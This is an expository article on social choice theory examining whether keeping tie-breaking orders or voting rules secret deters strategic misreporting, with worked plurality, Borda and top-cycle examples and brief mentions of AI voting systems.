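# Secret and random tie-breaking as a defence against strategic misreporting

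## How a known tie-breaker rewards a false report

Groups often make decisions by collecting members' preferences and applying a fixed rule to them. Committees hire this way, electorates fill offices, and developers of AI systems combine several models' answers by a vote. If the rule produces a tie, something else must break it, such as alphabetical order, a coin toss or a chairperson. A participant who can predict how the tie will be broken may get a better result by misreporting her preferences. Social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, calls this manipulation or strategic voting. One possible remedy is to keep the tie-breaker secret or choose it at random, so that participants cannot plan around it.

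A *reporter* is anyone who submits a ranking or rating of the options for a rule to combine with those of others. In most of the literature, the reporters are voters. Endriss (2017), in *Computational Social Choice*, distinguishes the ballot a voter submits from her actual preference order and calls her truthful when the two match. A *misreport* is a report that differs from the reporter's true preferences and is meant to get her a better outcome.

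*Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori, 2025) defines a *social choice correspondence* as a rule that assigns a non-empty set of options, the *choice set*, to every possible list of reports. The choice set may hold one option or several, and a *tie-breaker* picks the final option from it. If F is the correspondence, p the list of reports and T the tie-breaker, the final outcome is T(F(p)). A reporter can change F(p) by changing her report. If T is a fixed ranking of the options, she can't influence it, but she may well know it.

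The examples below use plurality, the simplest common rule. Each option scores one point for every reporter who ranks it first, and the choice set contains the options with the highest score. A rule is *strategyproof* if no reporter can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

### Two small elections

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, begin with an election between a, b and c. Reporter 1 puts a first and reporter 2 puts b first. Reporter 3 prefers c to b and b to a. If all three are truthful, the options tie with one point each. Ties go to the option that comes first in the alphabet, so a wins, which is the worst result for reporter 3. If she names b instead of c, b wins outright with two points, and she gets her second choice.

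Suppose there are five reporters and three options, a, c and d. Two reporters name a, two name c, and the fifth prefers d to a and a to c. If the fifth reports truthfully, a and c tie on two points each, with d on one. If she names a instead, it wins alone with three points. This helps her only if the tie-breaking order places c above a, because c would otherwise have won the tie. Under alphabetical order, a would have won anyway.

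The table sets out both elections under every fixed order that makes a difference.

| Election | Tied option that stands highest in the order | Winner after the truth | Winner after the misreport | Effect on the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reporters | a | a | b | gain |
| Three reporters | b | b | b | none |
| Three reporters | c | c | b | loss |
| Five reporters | a | a | a | none |
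| Five reporters | c | c | a | gain |

In the five-reporter election, the misreport cannot leave the reporter worse off under any tie-breaking order, because she abandons d, which could not have won. In the three-reporter election, she abandons c, which was in the tie and would have won under some orders, so she needs to know the order to be sure that naming b is wise. Once she knows it, she can easily find her best report under plurality by checking the result of naming each option in turn.

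### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

These are not oddities of plurality. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that almost every rule with a single winner has the same weakness. Suppose that a rule always returns exactly one option, that there are at least three options, and that reporters may submit any ranking. Then at least one of the following is true:

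- one fixed reporter's favourite always wins, whatever the others report
- some option can never win
- some reporter can, in some situation, gain by a misreport.

Few groups would accept a dictator or an option that cannot win, so in practice their rule can be manipulated. With only two options the theorem does not apply, and simple majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie.

Endriss derives the theorem through a property called strong monotonicity. If x wins and some reporters then change their rankings but keep x above every option it was above before, x must still win. Every strategyproof rule with a single winner has this property, and with three or more options that can all win, only dictatorships have it. Plurality with an alphabetical tie-breaker violates strong monotonicity in the three-reporter election. When reporter 3 switches from c, b, a to b, c, a, option a stays at the bottom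 of her ranking but stops winning.

The theorem assumes a single winner, but Endriss notes that no natural voting rule guarantees one without a tie-breaker. Brandt (2010), in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, illustrates the difficulty with two people, one who prefers option a and one who prefers option b. Suppose a rule picks a. If it treats the options alike, swapping their names in both rankings must make b the winner. But the swap produces the same two rankings with the people exchanged, so a rule that treats people alike must still pick a. Therefore no rule can treat both options and people alike and always return one winner from the preferences alone. Brandt accepts that a group needs a single outcome in the end, but objects to a theory that requires the preferences alone to determine it.

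One possible way around the theorem is to let the rule return a choice set and study whether reporters can gain when the outcome is a set. Researchers have found such rules that are strategyproof under particular assumptions about how people compare sets. But Conitzer and Walsh point out that most groups need one winner, and if they add any fixed procedure for picking it, such as taking the alphabetically first member of the set, the result is a single-winner rule and the theorem applies again. The positive results hold only if the final step is left unspecified and reporters respond in a particular way to not knowing it.

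The theorem still applies when the tie-breaking order is secret. Whatever ranking the organizers have chosen, plurality combined with that ranking has situations in which somebody would gain by misreporting, but secrecy can stop that person from recognizing them. Brandt asks whether a designer can exploit this uncertainty to make truthful reporting safe. The answer depends on what reporters believe and how much risk they will take.

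Conitzer and Walsh list several harms of manipulation. One is that less informed voters cast less effective votes than well-informed ones. A hidden tie-breaker that a few insiders can work out would make that harm worse, because the other voters wouldn't know how ties will be broken. Another harm is wasted effort, since each voter may gain by working out how to manipulate, even though all of them would be better off if nobody spent time on it.

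### What a reporter may not know

A *secret order* is a ranking of the options that is settled in advance and hidden from reporters, and the highest-ranked tied option wins. An order can be secret by accident. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) examines datasets in which 100 people labelled each item and the most popular label counts as correct. In 28 items across three sets of 1,000, the top labels were exactly tied. The ChaosNLI dataset resolved such ties by the order in which a Python counting tool stored the labels, which nobody had chosen or documented. The labellers had no reason to misreport, and the effect was small. Reversing all 28 ties changed the measured accuracy of a panel of AI judges by at most 0.7 percentage points. But the tie-breaker was fixed, and anyone who read the code could have found it.

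In a *tie lottery*, the organizers announce that they will draw the winner at random from the tied options, with equal chances unless they state otherwise. Reporters know the procedure but cannot know its result. A lottery differs from a secret order mainly in when the draw takes place. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) begins its tie-breaking by ranking the candidates at random. That ranking is a secret order if officials draw it before the vote and keep it hidden. It becomes a lottery if they announce the draw but hold it after the votes are in, so that no result can leak while people are voting.

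A reporter who knows the tie-breaker can still do worse by misreporting if she is wrong about what the others will report. In the three-reporter election, suppose that reporter 3 knows ties go alphabetically but is wrong about reporter 2, who names c. Reporting truthfully would make c, her favourite, the outright winner, but naming b produces a three-way tie, which a, her least favourite, wins.

Most of the theory assumes that the manipulator can see every other ballot. Endriss concedes that this is not always realistic, but defends it for small committees and, more generally, because anyone who designs a protection should assume the worst case. Berzi and colleagues relax the assumption with a model in which a reporter knows only that the others' reports belong to some set of possibilities. She misreports if doing so never hurts her within that set and helps her at least once. Experiments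 on AI systems can provide full information exactly as the theory assumes. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a language model acts as one voter, and its prompt contains its true ranking, all the other ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. A program then tries every ballot the model could have cast and checks whether the one it chose was profitable. This check is possible because the fixed tie-breaking order gives every ballot exactly one outcome.

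### When a secret order and a lottery come to the same thing

A secret order and a lottery are identical defences against a reporter who meets two conditions. First, she maximizes expected utility, meaning that she assigns a number to each option and picks the report with the highest average, weighted by probability. Second, she considers every possible order equally likely and unrelated to what the others report.

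Let there be m options in all and k of them in the choice set X. There are m! possible orders. By symmetry, each member of X stands above all the other members in exactly m!/k of them, so each wins the tie with probability 1/k. A uniform tie lottery gives it the same probability. Writing u(x) for her utility from option x, the value of any report that leads to X is therefore the same under both arrangements:

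expected utility of X = (1/k) × the sum of u(x) over all x in X

With three options, for example, a, b and c are each on top in two of the six orders. For a tie between only a and c, three orders favour each. The equality holds whatever she and the others report, so any report that is best against the secret order is also best against the lottery.

The one real difference between a secret order and a lottery is that a secret order would use the same ranking to settle the tie after a true report and the tie after a false one, while a lottery would settle each independently. This difference doesn't affect her decision, because she averages over the possible outcomes of each report separately.

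The equivalence fails when her beliefs are uneven. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*, model a person who gives each option a weight for how likely it is to survive a later tie-breaking stage. Within a choice set, an option's probability is its weight divided by the total weight of the set. Equal weights give the plain average above. In one of their examples, options a, b and c have utilities 1, 2 and 3 and weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The set {a, b, c} is then worth 1.7, compared with 2 under equal weights.

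Those utilities fit reporter 3, who likes c best and a least. Under an announced lottery, she is indifferent between reporting honestly and misreporting, because the three-way tie and a certain win for b are each worth 2 to her. Under a secret order that she suspects of favouring a, an honest report is worth only 1.7, so she does better to name b. If the weights she gives a and c are reversed, an honest report is worth 2.3 and she should stay honest. The two secret-order cases differ only in her guess about the order. Such guesses are rarely uniform in practice, since people who have used software will suspect that ties go alphabetically or to whichever option came first.

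The two defences also differ when a reporter refuses any risk of loss. She checks each possible order separately instead of averaging over them, and will name a in the five-reporter election because doing so leaves her no worse off under any order. The remaining difference is what observers can learn from past ties. If the organizers reuse the same secret order, observers can infer from any tie that a wins against c that a ranks higher, whereas a fresh lottery draw reveals nothing about the next one.

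A designer can easily produce many arbitrary fixed orders. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), which studies voting among language models, generates 300 by running each candidate answer through a hash function, which turns text into a scrambled number, with a different seed for each order. A single hashed order would serve as a secret order as long as its seed stayed private.

### AI models that make the final choice

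The *selector*, which may be a person, a simple program or an AI model, makes the final choice from the choice set. *Tree of Agents* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses an AI selector to answer multiple-choice questions about very long documents. Five AI agents each read part of the text, exchange findings and vote on the answer. If the vote is tied, the system consults one more independent agent. Its prompt states that a tie occurred, lists the tied answers, and instructs it to examine the agents' conclusions, choose one of the listed answers and justify the choice. The five voting agents have no motive to misreport, because they have no stake in which answer wins, but the same arrangement could be used with reporters who do. Those reporters would face a tie-breaker that is neither a written order nor an announced random draw. It would not be very random either, because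 Yu and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.01, at which a model gives nearly the same response each time it receives the same prompt. And since the extra agent reads the reasoning behind the tied answers, a reporter might be able to sway it by how she argues, which she could not do if ties were broken alphabetically.

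## Which false reports still pay when the order is secret

A reporter who doesn't know the tie-breaking order can predict choice sets but not always winners. Suppose that an honest report leads to a tie between a, b and c, and a false one leads to a tie between a and b. Which tie she should prefer depends on both how she ranks the three options and how she thinks the tie could be broken. Berzi and colleagues call any method of turning a ranking of options into a ranking of choice sets an *extension rule*. Two extension rules matter most here, because each matches one kind of ignorance about the tie-breaker.

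### Comparing ties without knowing how they will break

Jerry Kelly proposed the stricter of the two in 1977. Under the *Kelly comparison*, a voter prefers one choice set to another only if she likes each member of the first at least as much as each member of the second, with at least one strict preference. Brandt describes this as the position of someone who is completely unaware of the tie-breaking mechanism. Lederer (2023) explains in *Strategic Manipulation in Social Choice Theory* that, whatever the mechanism turns out to be, she likes the option it picks from the first set at least as much as the one it picks from the second.

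Suppose she prefers a to b and b to c. Under the Kelly comparison, she ranks {a} above {a, b}, and {b} above {b, c}. But she can't rank two different sets that share two or more options, because each shared option would have to be at least as good as the others. So she can't rank {a, b} against {a, b, c}. For all she knows, the mechanism would pick b from the smaller set and a from the larger one.

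A coin toss or a chairperson acting on a whim could break the two ties inconsistently, but a secret order could not, because the same ranking would settle both. A reporter who knows that a fixed order will break the tie, but not which one, can therefore rank more pairs of sets. She should prefer one set to another if its outcome is no worse for her under every order and better under at least one. Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, offer this as one justification for the *Fishburn comparison*, named after Peter Fishburn.

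She doesn't have to check the tie-breaking orders one at a time. Let Y be the choice set after a truthful report and X the choice set after a misreport, where X differs from Y.

- Suppose x is in X but not in Y, and y is any member of Y. Some order puts x first and y second. Under that order x wins from X and y wins from Y, so she must prefer x to y.
- Suppose y is in Y but not in X, and x is any member of X. Some order puts y first and x second. Under that order y wins from Y and x wins from X, so again she must prefer x to y.

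In other words, she must prefer every option that the misreport adds to everything in the old set, and everything in the new set to every option that the misreport removes. These two conditions are also sufficient. If an order picks different winners from X and Y, at least one winner belongs to only one set, because if both winners were in both sets, the order would pick the same option from each. One of the two conditions then applies, so she prefers the winner from X.

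The move from {a, b, c} to {a, b} passes because it adds nothing and removes only c, her least favourite. Four of the six possible orders put a or b on top and produce the same winner from both sets. The other two put c on top, so she gets a or b instead of c.

This move occurs under *negative plurality*, a rule under which each reporter in effect votes against the option she ranks last, and the options with the fewest votes against them form the choice set. Suppose two reporters both rank four options a, b, c, d. If both are honest, d gets two votes against it and the choice set is {a, b, c}. If one of them puts c last instead, c and d get one vote each and the choice set becomes {a, b}. Berzi and colleagues prove that with four options and two reporters, nobody can gain under negative plurality by the Kelly comparison, but somebody can gain by the Fishburn comparison. So secrecy prevents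 gains from misreporting here only if reporters are also unsure what kind of tie-breaker is used. If they learn that it is a fixed list, somebody can gain even without knowing its order.

A second argument for the Fishburn comparison replaces the fixed order with the tie-breaking weights of Karmokar and colleagues. Brandt and Lederer note that X beats Y in the Fishburn sense exactly when X has the higher expected utility for all possible weights and all utilities that fit the reporter's ranking. In the example from Karmokar and colleagues, where a is the worst option, removing it from the three-way tie raises the value of the tie from 1.7 to 2.4 under the unequal weights, and from 2 to 2.5 under equal ones. Any other weights would also give a gain, since taking the worst member out of a weighted average always raises it. Any reporter who believes ties are broken by such weights would therefore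 accept a Fishburn improvement, not only an unusually cautious one.

Many pairs of sets still can't be ranked. Lederer gives the example of {a, b} and {a, c}, again for someone who prefers a to b to c. If the hidden order is b, a, c, the first set yields b and the second yields a, so the second gives the better result even though it has c where the first has b.

Another undecided pair is {b}, a guaranteed second choice, and {a, c}, a tie between the best and the worst. Brandt and Lederer point out that several well-known impossibility theorems assume that a reporter would lie to change the outcome from {a, c} to {b}, and object that perhaps no reporter has such preferences. In the example from Karmokar and colleagues, b is worth 2 and the tie is worth about 1.57 under the unequal weights, so the reporter would prefer b. Under equal weights, both are worth 2.

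### The two plurality elections under secrecy

In the previous section's five-reporter election, the fifth reporter abandons her favourite, d, and turns a tie between a and c into a win for a, which she prefers to c. That misreport was safe under every fixed order. It even passes the Kelly comparison, because a is at least as good for her as either possible winner of the tie.

In this election, secrecy can give the voter a reason to misreport. If the organizers announced an alphabetical order, she would have no reason to abandon d. When they hide the order, she can't rule out that c would win, so naming a becomes worthwhile.

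Brandt and Lederer use an election of the same form to show that plurality fails their test. The same change in one person's ranking also benefits that person under several other rules, including Borda's rule, the maximin rule and Kemeny's rule.

In the three-reporter election, reporter 3 names b instead of c, which changes the outcome from {a, b, c} to {b}. This removes a, her least favourite, but also c, her favourite. The misreport gives her a better result under two of the six orders and a worse one under two others, so neither comparison can settle whether she should misreport.

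Reporter 3 has to gamble either way, and her choice depends on her temperament. A *pessimist* compares choice sets by their worst members and an *optimist* by their best. A pessimist assumes that a would win the three-way tie, so she names b. An optimist assumes that c would win and reports honestly. These two types also appear in later versions of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs* (Duggan and Schwartz, 2000) gives one that allows for ties.

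Holliday and Pacuit (2019), in *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method*, give an example of a false report that an optimist would make and a pessimist would not. It uses *Borda's rule*, under which each reporter gives no points to her last option, one point to the option above it, and so on up her ranking. Two reporters rank the options a, b, c, one ranks them b, a, c, and two rank them c, b, a. The scores are 5 for a, 6 for b and 4 for c, so b wins. If one of the first two reporters submits a, c, b instead, all three options have 5 points. She has given up a certain win for her second choice to get a three-way tie that includes her favourite.

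The table sets out the four elections discussed so far. It identifies each option by its place in the misreporting person's true ranking.

| Election | After the truth | After the misreport | Kelly | Fishburn | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, five reporters | second, third | second | better | better | better | same |
| Negative plurality, two reporters | first, second, third | first, second | undecided | better | better | same |
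| Plurality, three reporters | first, second, third | second | undecided | undecided | better | worse |
| Borda, five reporters | second | first, second, third | undecided | undecided | worse | better |

Secrecy does protect very small groups that use plurality. Berzi and colleagues prove that with two or three reporters, no misreport under plurality passes the Kelly comparison, while with four or more reporters and at least three options, some misreport passes it in at least one situation. With three reporters, if two agree, the third can't change the result. If all three name different options, each reporter's favourite is in the tie, and she can change the result only by removing her favourite from the choice set, so no misreport passes the Fishburn comparison either. With four reporters, her favourite may have one vote, a rival two, and an option she prefers to the rival one. If she votes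 for that option instead, she creates a tie between it and the rival, which is at worst as bad for her as the honest result.

### Sure, safe and expected misreports

Holliday and Pacuit study a more general situation, in which a reporter knows all the other reports but not which of several voting rules will apply. They call the rules she considers possible the uncertainty set. A secret order is a special case, because each possible order turns a rule such as Borda's into a different rule with a single winner. Holliday and Pacuit distinguish three policies she might follow.

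A *sure misreport* gives the voter a strictly better outcome under every rule in the uncertainty set. Holliday and Pacuit have in mind a hiring committee whose members have already discussed the candidates and know each other's opinions. A member who submits a false ranking will be noticed and may lose her colleagues' respect, so she will do it only if she is certain to gain.

A *safe misreport* never leads to a worse result for the person making it than the truth would, and sometimes leads to a better one. It suits somebody who faces no penalty for lying but doesn't want to cause a worse result by accident.

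A misreport is *expected* if it is more likely to improve the reporter's outcome than to worsen it, given the probabilities she assigns to the possible tie-breaking orders. If Reporter 3 considers all six orders equally likely, her misreport does not qualify, because it helps her under two orders and hurts her under two.

The last definition counts the rules that help and the rules that hurt, and ignores how much she gains or loses. Holliday and Pacuit give a case with three rules. Borda's rule is one. *Baldwin's rule* repeatedly removes the option with the lowest Borda score. *Hare's rule*, a form of instant-runoff voting, repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places until one option has a majority. A reporter who prefers c to b and b to a can misreport with the following effect:

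| Rule | Winner after the truth | Winner after the misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | c | a |
| Baldwin | a | b |
| Hare | a | b |

The misreport improves her outcome under two of the rules and worsens it under one, so it is an expected misreport if the rules are equally likely. But she gives up a one-third chance of c, her favourite. Suppose c is worth 1 to her, b is worth t and a is worth 0. Honesty is then worth 1/3 on average and the misreport is worth 2t/3, so she does better by misreporting only if t is more than 1/2, meaning that b is closer in value to c than to a.

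Keeping the tie-breaking order secret works best against the most cautious agent, who misreports only when she is sure to get a winner she prefers. If the choice sets from her true and false reports share an option, an order that ranks that option first gives the same winner either way, so she can't be sure of gaining. When she knows nothing about the order, she can therefore be sure only if the two sets have no option in common and she prefers every option in the false report's set to every option in the true report's set.

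Holliday and Pacuit prove that with three options and at least four reporters, no misreport under Borda's rule meets this standard. Suppose a reporter ranks x first, y second and z third, so her honest report gives them 2, 1 and 0 points. Misreporting cannot raise x's score or lower z's, but it can raise y's score by one point, lower it by one point or leave it unchanged.

- If x is already in the honest choice set, nothing could be better than x, so there is no sure gain.
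- If the honest choice set is {z}, then z leads y by at least one point. She can raise y by one point at most, which is enough for a tie but not to remove z.
- If the honest choice set is {y} or {y, z}, a sure gain would require x to win alone. But x trails y by at least one point, and she can lower y by one point at most. At best x and y tie.

Hiding the order leaves a reporter with no certain gain from a false report, but she may still have a chance of one. In another example from Holliday and Pacuit, two reporters rank the options c, a, b and three rank them a, c, b. Under Borda's rule a has 8 points, c has 7 and b has none, so a wins. If one of the first two reporters submits c, b, a instead, she moves a point from a to b, which cannot win, and a and c tie on 7 points. She gets her favourite if the secret order puts c above a, and otherwise a wins as it would have anyway, so even a careful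 reporter has no reason to avoid the false report.

Such opportunities are common. Holliday and Pacuit searched all possible lists of reports by computer and found that, with three options and four reporters, somebody can improve the Borda choice set in the Kelly sense by misreporting in 25% of them. Every Kelly improvement is also a Fishburn improvement, and a Fishburn improvement is a safe misreport under a secret order. So even when the order is hidden, at least a quarter of these lists give somebody a misreport that might help her and cannot hurt her.

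With four options, some misreports are again certain to succeed. Lederer observes that a misreport under Borda's rule can sometimes replace one sole winner with another, so the tie-breaker does not affect the result. This can happen with just three reporters, when one ranks the options a, b, c, d and the other two rank them b, a, c, d. The honest scores are 7 for a, 8 for b, 3 for c and 0 for d, so b wins. If the first reporter instead submits a, c, d, b, the scores become 7 for a, 6 for b, 4 for c and 1 for d. Her favourite, a, now wins outright, with no tie before or after the lie.

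### Keeping the rule itself secret

If hiding the order is not enough, the organizers could also hide the rule. Holliday and Pacuit consider this implausible for a democratic election but reasonable for the chair of a hiring committee, especially if the members regard all the possible rules as fair and want to discourage strategic reports. They add that the chair must choose the rule before seeing the rankings, because otherwise she could pick whichever rule favours her own candidate.

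To measure how much this helps, they used computer searches to calculate, for each rule and each pair of rules, the share of all possible lists of reports in which at least one person has a sure misreport. For these searches, they left ties unbroken and used the Kelly comparison, so a move from {a} to {a, c} counts as a certain gain for someone who prefers c.

Pairing Borda's rule with a closely related rule gives the best results. One such rule, *Strict Nanson*, repeatedly removes every option whose Borda score is below the average. With three options and four reporters, 25% of the lists contain a sure misreport if everyone knows that the rule is Borda, and 15% if everyone knows it is Strict Nanson. If reporters know only that it is one of the two, the share is zero. Holliday and Pacuit prove that with three options the share is also zero for any larger number of reporters, and that pairing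 Borda with Baldwin's rule works equally well.

With seven reporters and three options, 29% of the lists contain a sure misreport under plurality. This falls to 9% if reporters think the rule might also be Hare's, but the share is already 9% under Hare's rule alone. The uncertainty would therefore help an organizer who insists on plurality, but one willing to use Hare's rule could announce it and do just as well.

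These percentages are calculated as if every possible list of reports were equally likely. Real groups tend to agree more than that, so the percentages are better for comparing rules than for predicting how often people will have a reason to lie. They also vary with the size of the group. *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (2024) notes that a single voter can change the result only when an election is very close, which is when ties matter, and that whether the number of voters is even or odd can make a large difference. Stable Voting, for example, is barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10, because 10 voters can split evenly between two candidates. When they do, Stable Voting returns fewer ties than some other methods, which gives a single voter more power.

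Keeping the voting rule secret has limits similar to those of keeping the order secret. An optimist can still gain by misreporting with only three options. The misreport that turned a win for b into a three-way tie in the Borda election has the same effect under Baldwin's rule, Strict Nanson and a variant called Weak Nanson, so an optimist gains from it whichever of the four rules is in use.

With four options, even someone who relies on the Kelly comparison can find sure misreports. If there are three reporters, the pair of Borda and Baldwin no longer rules them out. Adding a third rule does, namely *Coombs*, which repeatedly removes the option that most reporters rank last. But with four reporters, Holliday and Pacuit found an election that defeats ten of their eleven rules at once:

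- reporter 1 ranks the options a, b, c, d
- reporter 2 ranks them b, d, c, a
- reporters 3 and 4 both rank them c, a, b, d.

All ten rules make c the only winner. If reporter 1 copies reporter 2's ranking, all ten return a tie between b and c, which she prefers to c alone, so it makes no difference how many of the ten the organizers might use. Holliday and Pacuit also show how to extend the example to larger elections, by adding options that everybody ranks last and by adding groups of 24 reporters whose rankings of the original four options cancel out. If the organizers hid the tie-breaking order as well as the rule, reporter 1 would gain only if b stood above c, but she would lose nothing otherwise, so her misreport would still be safe.

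Safe misreports are much harder to prevent in general, and uncertainty about the rule can make them more frequent. With three options and seven reporters, more lists contain a safe misreport when people are unsure whether the rule is Borda's or Hare's than when they know it is either one. Adding Hare's rule as a possibility removes the Borda misreports that would backfire under Hare's rule, but it adds misreports that help under Hare's rule and change nothing under Borda's. If it adds more than it removes, more people have a reason to lie. Similarly, in the five-reporter plurality election, hiding the order gave the fifth reporter a reason to abandon d that she wouldn't have had under an alphabetical order.

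Small changes in the size of the group can reverse the effect. With six reporters, the same pair has fewer safe misreports than Borda's rule alone, though still more than Hare's rule alone. Pairing Coombs with Hare's rule at that size gives fewer than either rule alone, but Holliday and Pacuit found no pair that does this with seven reporters. An organizer who wants to use secrecy against safe misreports would therefore have to do these calculations for her own group, and reporters with access to the results might work out which rule she has in mind.

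Holliday and Pacuit describe a way to eliminate safe misreports. For a given reporter, the organizers add a special rule for every pair of options, under which the winner is whichever of the two that reporter ranks higher. Any false ranking reverses at least one pair. If the special rule for that pair is in force, the option she likes less wins, so every lie carries a risk. These rules can also turn an expected misreport into an even bet. In the election where one reporter moved a below b to create a tie between a and c, suppose that Borda, Coombs and her special rule for a and b are equally likely. The lie helps her under Borda, changes nothing under Coombs, and makes b win instead of a under the special rule. To protect against everyone, the organizers would need such rules for every member of the group, and each rule lets one person choose the winner from only two options. Holliday and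 Pacuit accept that people would consider these rules unreasonable on their own. The rules also deter lying only if reporters believe that the organizers might use them.

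## Which rules become truthful under secrecy, and at what price

Under plurality and Borda's rule, some reporters have a safe misreport however well the organizers hide the tie-breaking order, but other rules prevent this. A rule is *Kelly-strategyproof* if no misreport ever passes the Kelly comparison. Brandt found a property that guarantees this when reporters submit strict rankings, with no two options ranked equally. A rule is *Fishburn-strategyproof* if no misreport ever passes the Fishburn comparison. An organizer with a secret order needs this more demanding condition, because it means that nobody has a safe misreport even if everyone knows that a fixed order will settle the tie.

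### Set-monotonicity

Brandt's property is *set-monotonicity*. If an option is outside the choice set and a reporter moves it down her ranking, the choice set must not change.

Plurality lacks this property. In the five-reporter election, a and c tie, and d is outside the choice set. The fifth reporter's safe misreport moves d from first place to second, which shrinks the choice set from {a, c} to {a}.

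To see why set-monotonicity rules out such gains, suppose that a reporter has a misreport that passes the Kelly comparison. Let Y be the choice set after her true report, X the choice set after the misreport, and m the member of X that she likes least. Everything in X is then at m or higher in her true ranking. Everything in Y is at m or lower, because she likes everything in X at least as much as everything in Y. Now consider a third ranking that puts m and everything she truly prefers to m at the top, in the order of her misreport, and all the other options below them, in their true order.

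- Compare the third ranking with the true one. Each member of Y still has beneath it everything that it had beneath it before. She can therefore get from one ranking to the other by swapping neighbours, and each swap lowers an option outside Y. By set-monotonicity, the choice set is still Y.
- Compare the third ranking with the misreport. Each member of X still has beneath it everything that the misreport put there, so by the same reasoning the choice set is still X.

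The third ranking can't produce two different choice sets, so X equals Y and the misreport changed nothing. Brandt notes that the argument also covers groups that coordinate their misreports.

For rules that always return a single winner, set-monotonicity is the same as strong monotonicity, the property that leads to dictatorship in the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. When ties are allowed, rules much more acceptable than dictatorship also satisfy set-monotonicity.

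### Rules that pass

Several of these rules rely on majority comparisons. One option *beats* another if more reporters prefer it to the other than the reverse, and a *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other. The following rules are set-monotonic:

- the *Condorcet rule*, which returns the Condorcet winner if there is one and all the options otherwise
- the *top cycle*, which returns the smallest set whose members all beat every option outside it
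- the *Pareto rule*, which drops an option only if everyone prefers some other option to it
- the *omninomination rule*, which returns every option that at least one reporter ranks first.

The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set, which are more selective, are also set-monotonic. The bipartisan set treats the vote as a game in which two players each name an option and the player whose option beats the other's wins. It returns the options that the players would use in equilibrium. Plurality, plurality with a runoff, Borda's rule and Copeland's rule are not even Kelly-strategyproof.

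The five-reporter election shows how the top cycle changes a reporter's position. Brandt and Lederer give full rankings for an election of this form, which in the labels used here are:

- reporters 1 and 2 rank the options c, d, a
- reporters 3 and 4 rank them a, c, d
- reporter 5 ranks them d, a, c.

Option c beats d by four to one, d beats a by three to two, and a beats c by three to two. No smaller set beats everything outside it, so the top cycle is {a, c, d}. If reporter 5 moves a above d, a beats both of the others and wins alone. This misreport was safe under plurality, because d could not have won. Under the top cycle, d is part of the tie, so of the six possible orders, the misreport helps her under the two that put c first and hurts her under the two that put d first. The only other result she can bring about is a win for c, her least favourite, so she has no safe misreport.

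This result depends on secrecy. If reporter 5 learned that c was first in the order, she would put a on top and gain.

Brandt and Lederer show that the top cycle is Fishburn-strategyproof in general. Suppose that a misreport only removes options from the choice set. It passes the Fishburn comparison only if the reporter truly prefers every remaining option to every removed one. The remaining options beat the removed ones after the misreport, and her true report supports them at least as strongly, so they would beat the removed ones under the true report too. They would also beat everything outside the original choice set. The remaining options would therefore form a smaller set whose members beat every option outside it, and the top cycle would not have returned the larger set. Similar reasoning rules out misreports that add options.

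An organizer has few alternatives. Many well-known rules, including those of Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and Schulze, use only the majority margins, meaning how many more reporters prefer x to y than y to x. Brandt and Lederer prove that among all such rules, the top cycle is the only one that meets three conditions:

- it is Fishburn-strategyproof
- it gives the same result if every reporter is replaced by the same number of copies
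- for every set of options, some list of reports makes it return exactly that set.

The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set therefore give weaker protection than the top cycle. Both are Kelly-strategyproof, but with enough options and reporters, some misreports give the reporter a better outcome by the Fishburn comparison. As with negative plurality, the protection may end once reporters learn that the tie-breaker is a fixed list.

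### Larger ties

The drawback of these rules is that they often leave more options in the choice set, so more depends on the hidden tie-breaker. In the election above, the top cycle leaves all three options, while plurality leaves two.

The omninomination rule is an extreme case. If 99 of 100 reporters rank a first and one ranks b first, the rule puts both in the choice set. If the organizers draw their secret tie-breaking order at random, b wins half the time.

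Brandt points out that any rule that always returns more than n/2 + 1 of the n options is Kelly-strategyproof, however it chooses them. With ten options, it would have to return at least seven. Any two sets of seven then share at least four options, and the Kelly comparison cannot rank two different sets that share more than one. Nobody can therefore identify a gain from misreporting, but the reports narrow the choice very little.

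The top cycle is more decisive, but it can keep an option that everyone considers worse than another. Suppose that three reporters rank four options as follows:

- reporter 1 ranks them a, b, c, d
- reporter 2 ranks them d, a, b, c
- reporter 3 ranks them c, d, a, b.

All three prefer a to b. But b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, so the top cycle contains all four options, and a secret order with b at the top would elect b. Brandt and Lederer show that an organizer can avoid this by first removing every option that everyone ranks below the same other option, and then computing the top cycle of the rest. That procedure is still Fishburn-strategyproof, but it would not be if she did the two steps in the opposite order.

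Brandt and Lederer consider the drawback tolerable. Large groups are unlikely to prefer one option to another unanimously, and most real elections that have been studied have a Condorcet winner. The top cycle then contains only that option, so no tie-break is needed. This reasoning is less reassuring for small committees.

### Reporters who are indifferent

The positive results depend on strict rankings, but many people are indifferent between some options and may not want to order every pair in a long list. If the rule lets them rank options as equal, most of the protection against misreporting disappears.

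Brandt proves that if reporters may be indifferent between options, no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner is Kelly-strategyproof when there are three or more options and enough reporters. His construction for three options uses nine reporters. For each option, two reporters like it least and are indifferent between the other two options. The remaining three reporters rank the options a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. The reports treat the options symmetrically, so we can assume that b is in the choice set.

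Two reporters like b least and are indifferent between a and c. One of them claims to prefer a to c. If this removes b from the choice set, she gains, because she is equally happy with a and c. If b remains, the other reporter makes the same claim. Option a then beats b by four to three and c by five to four, so it wins alone, and the second reporter gains. Either way, someone gains by claiming a preference she doesn't have, whatever tie-breaker the organizers use.

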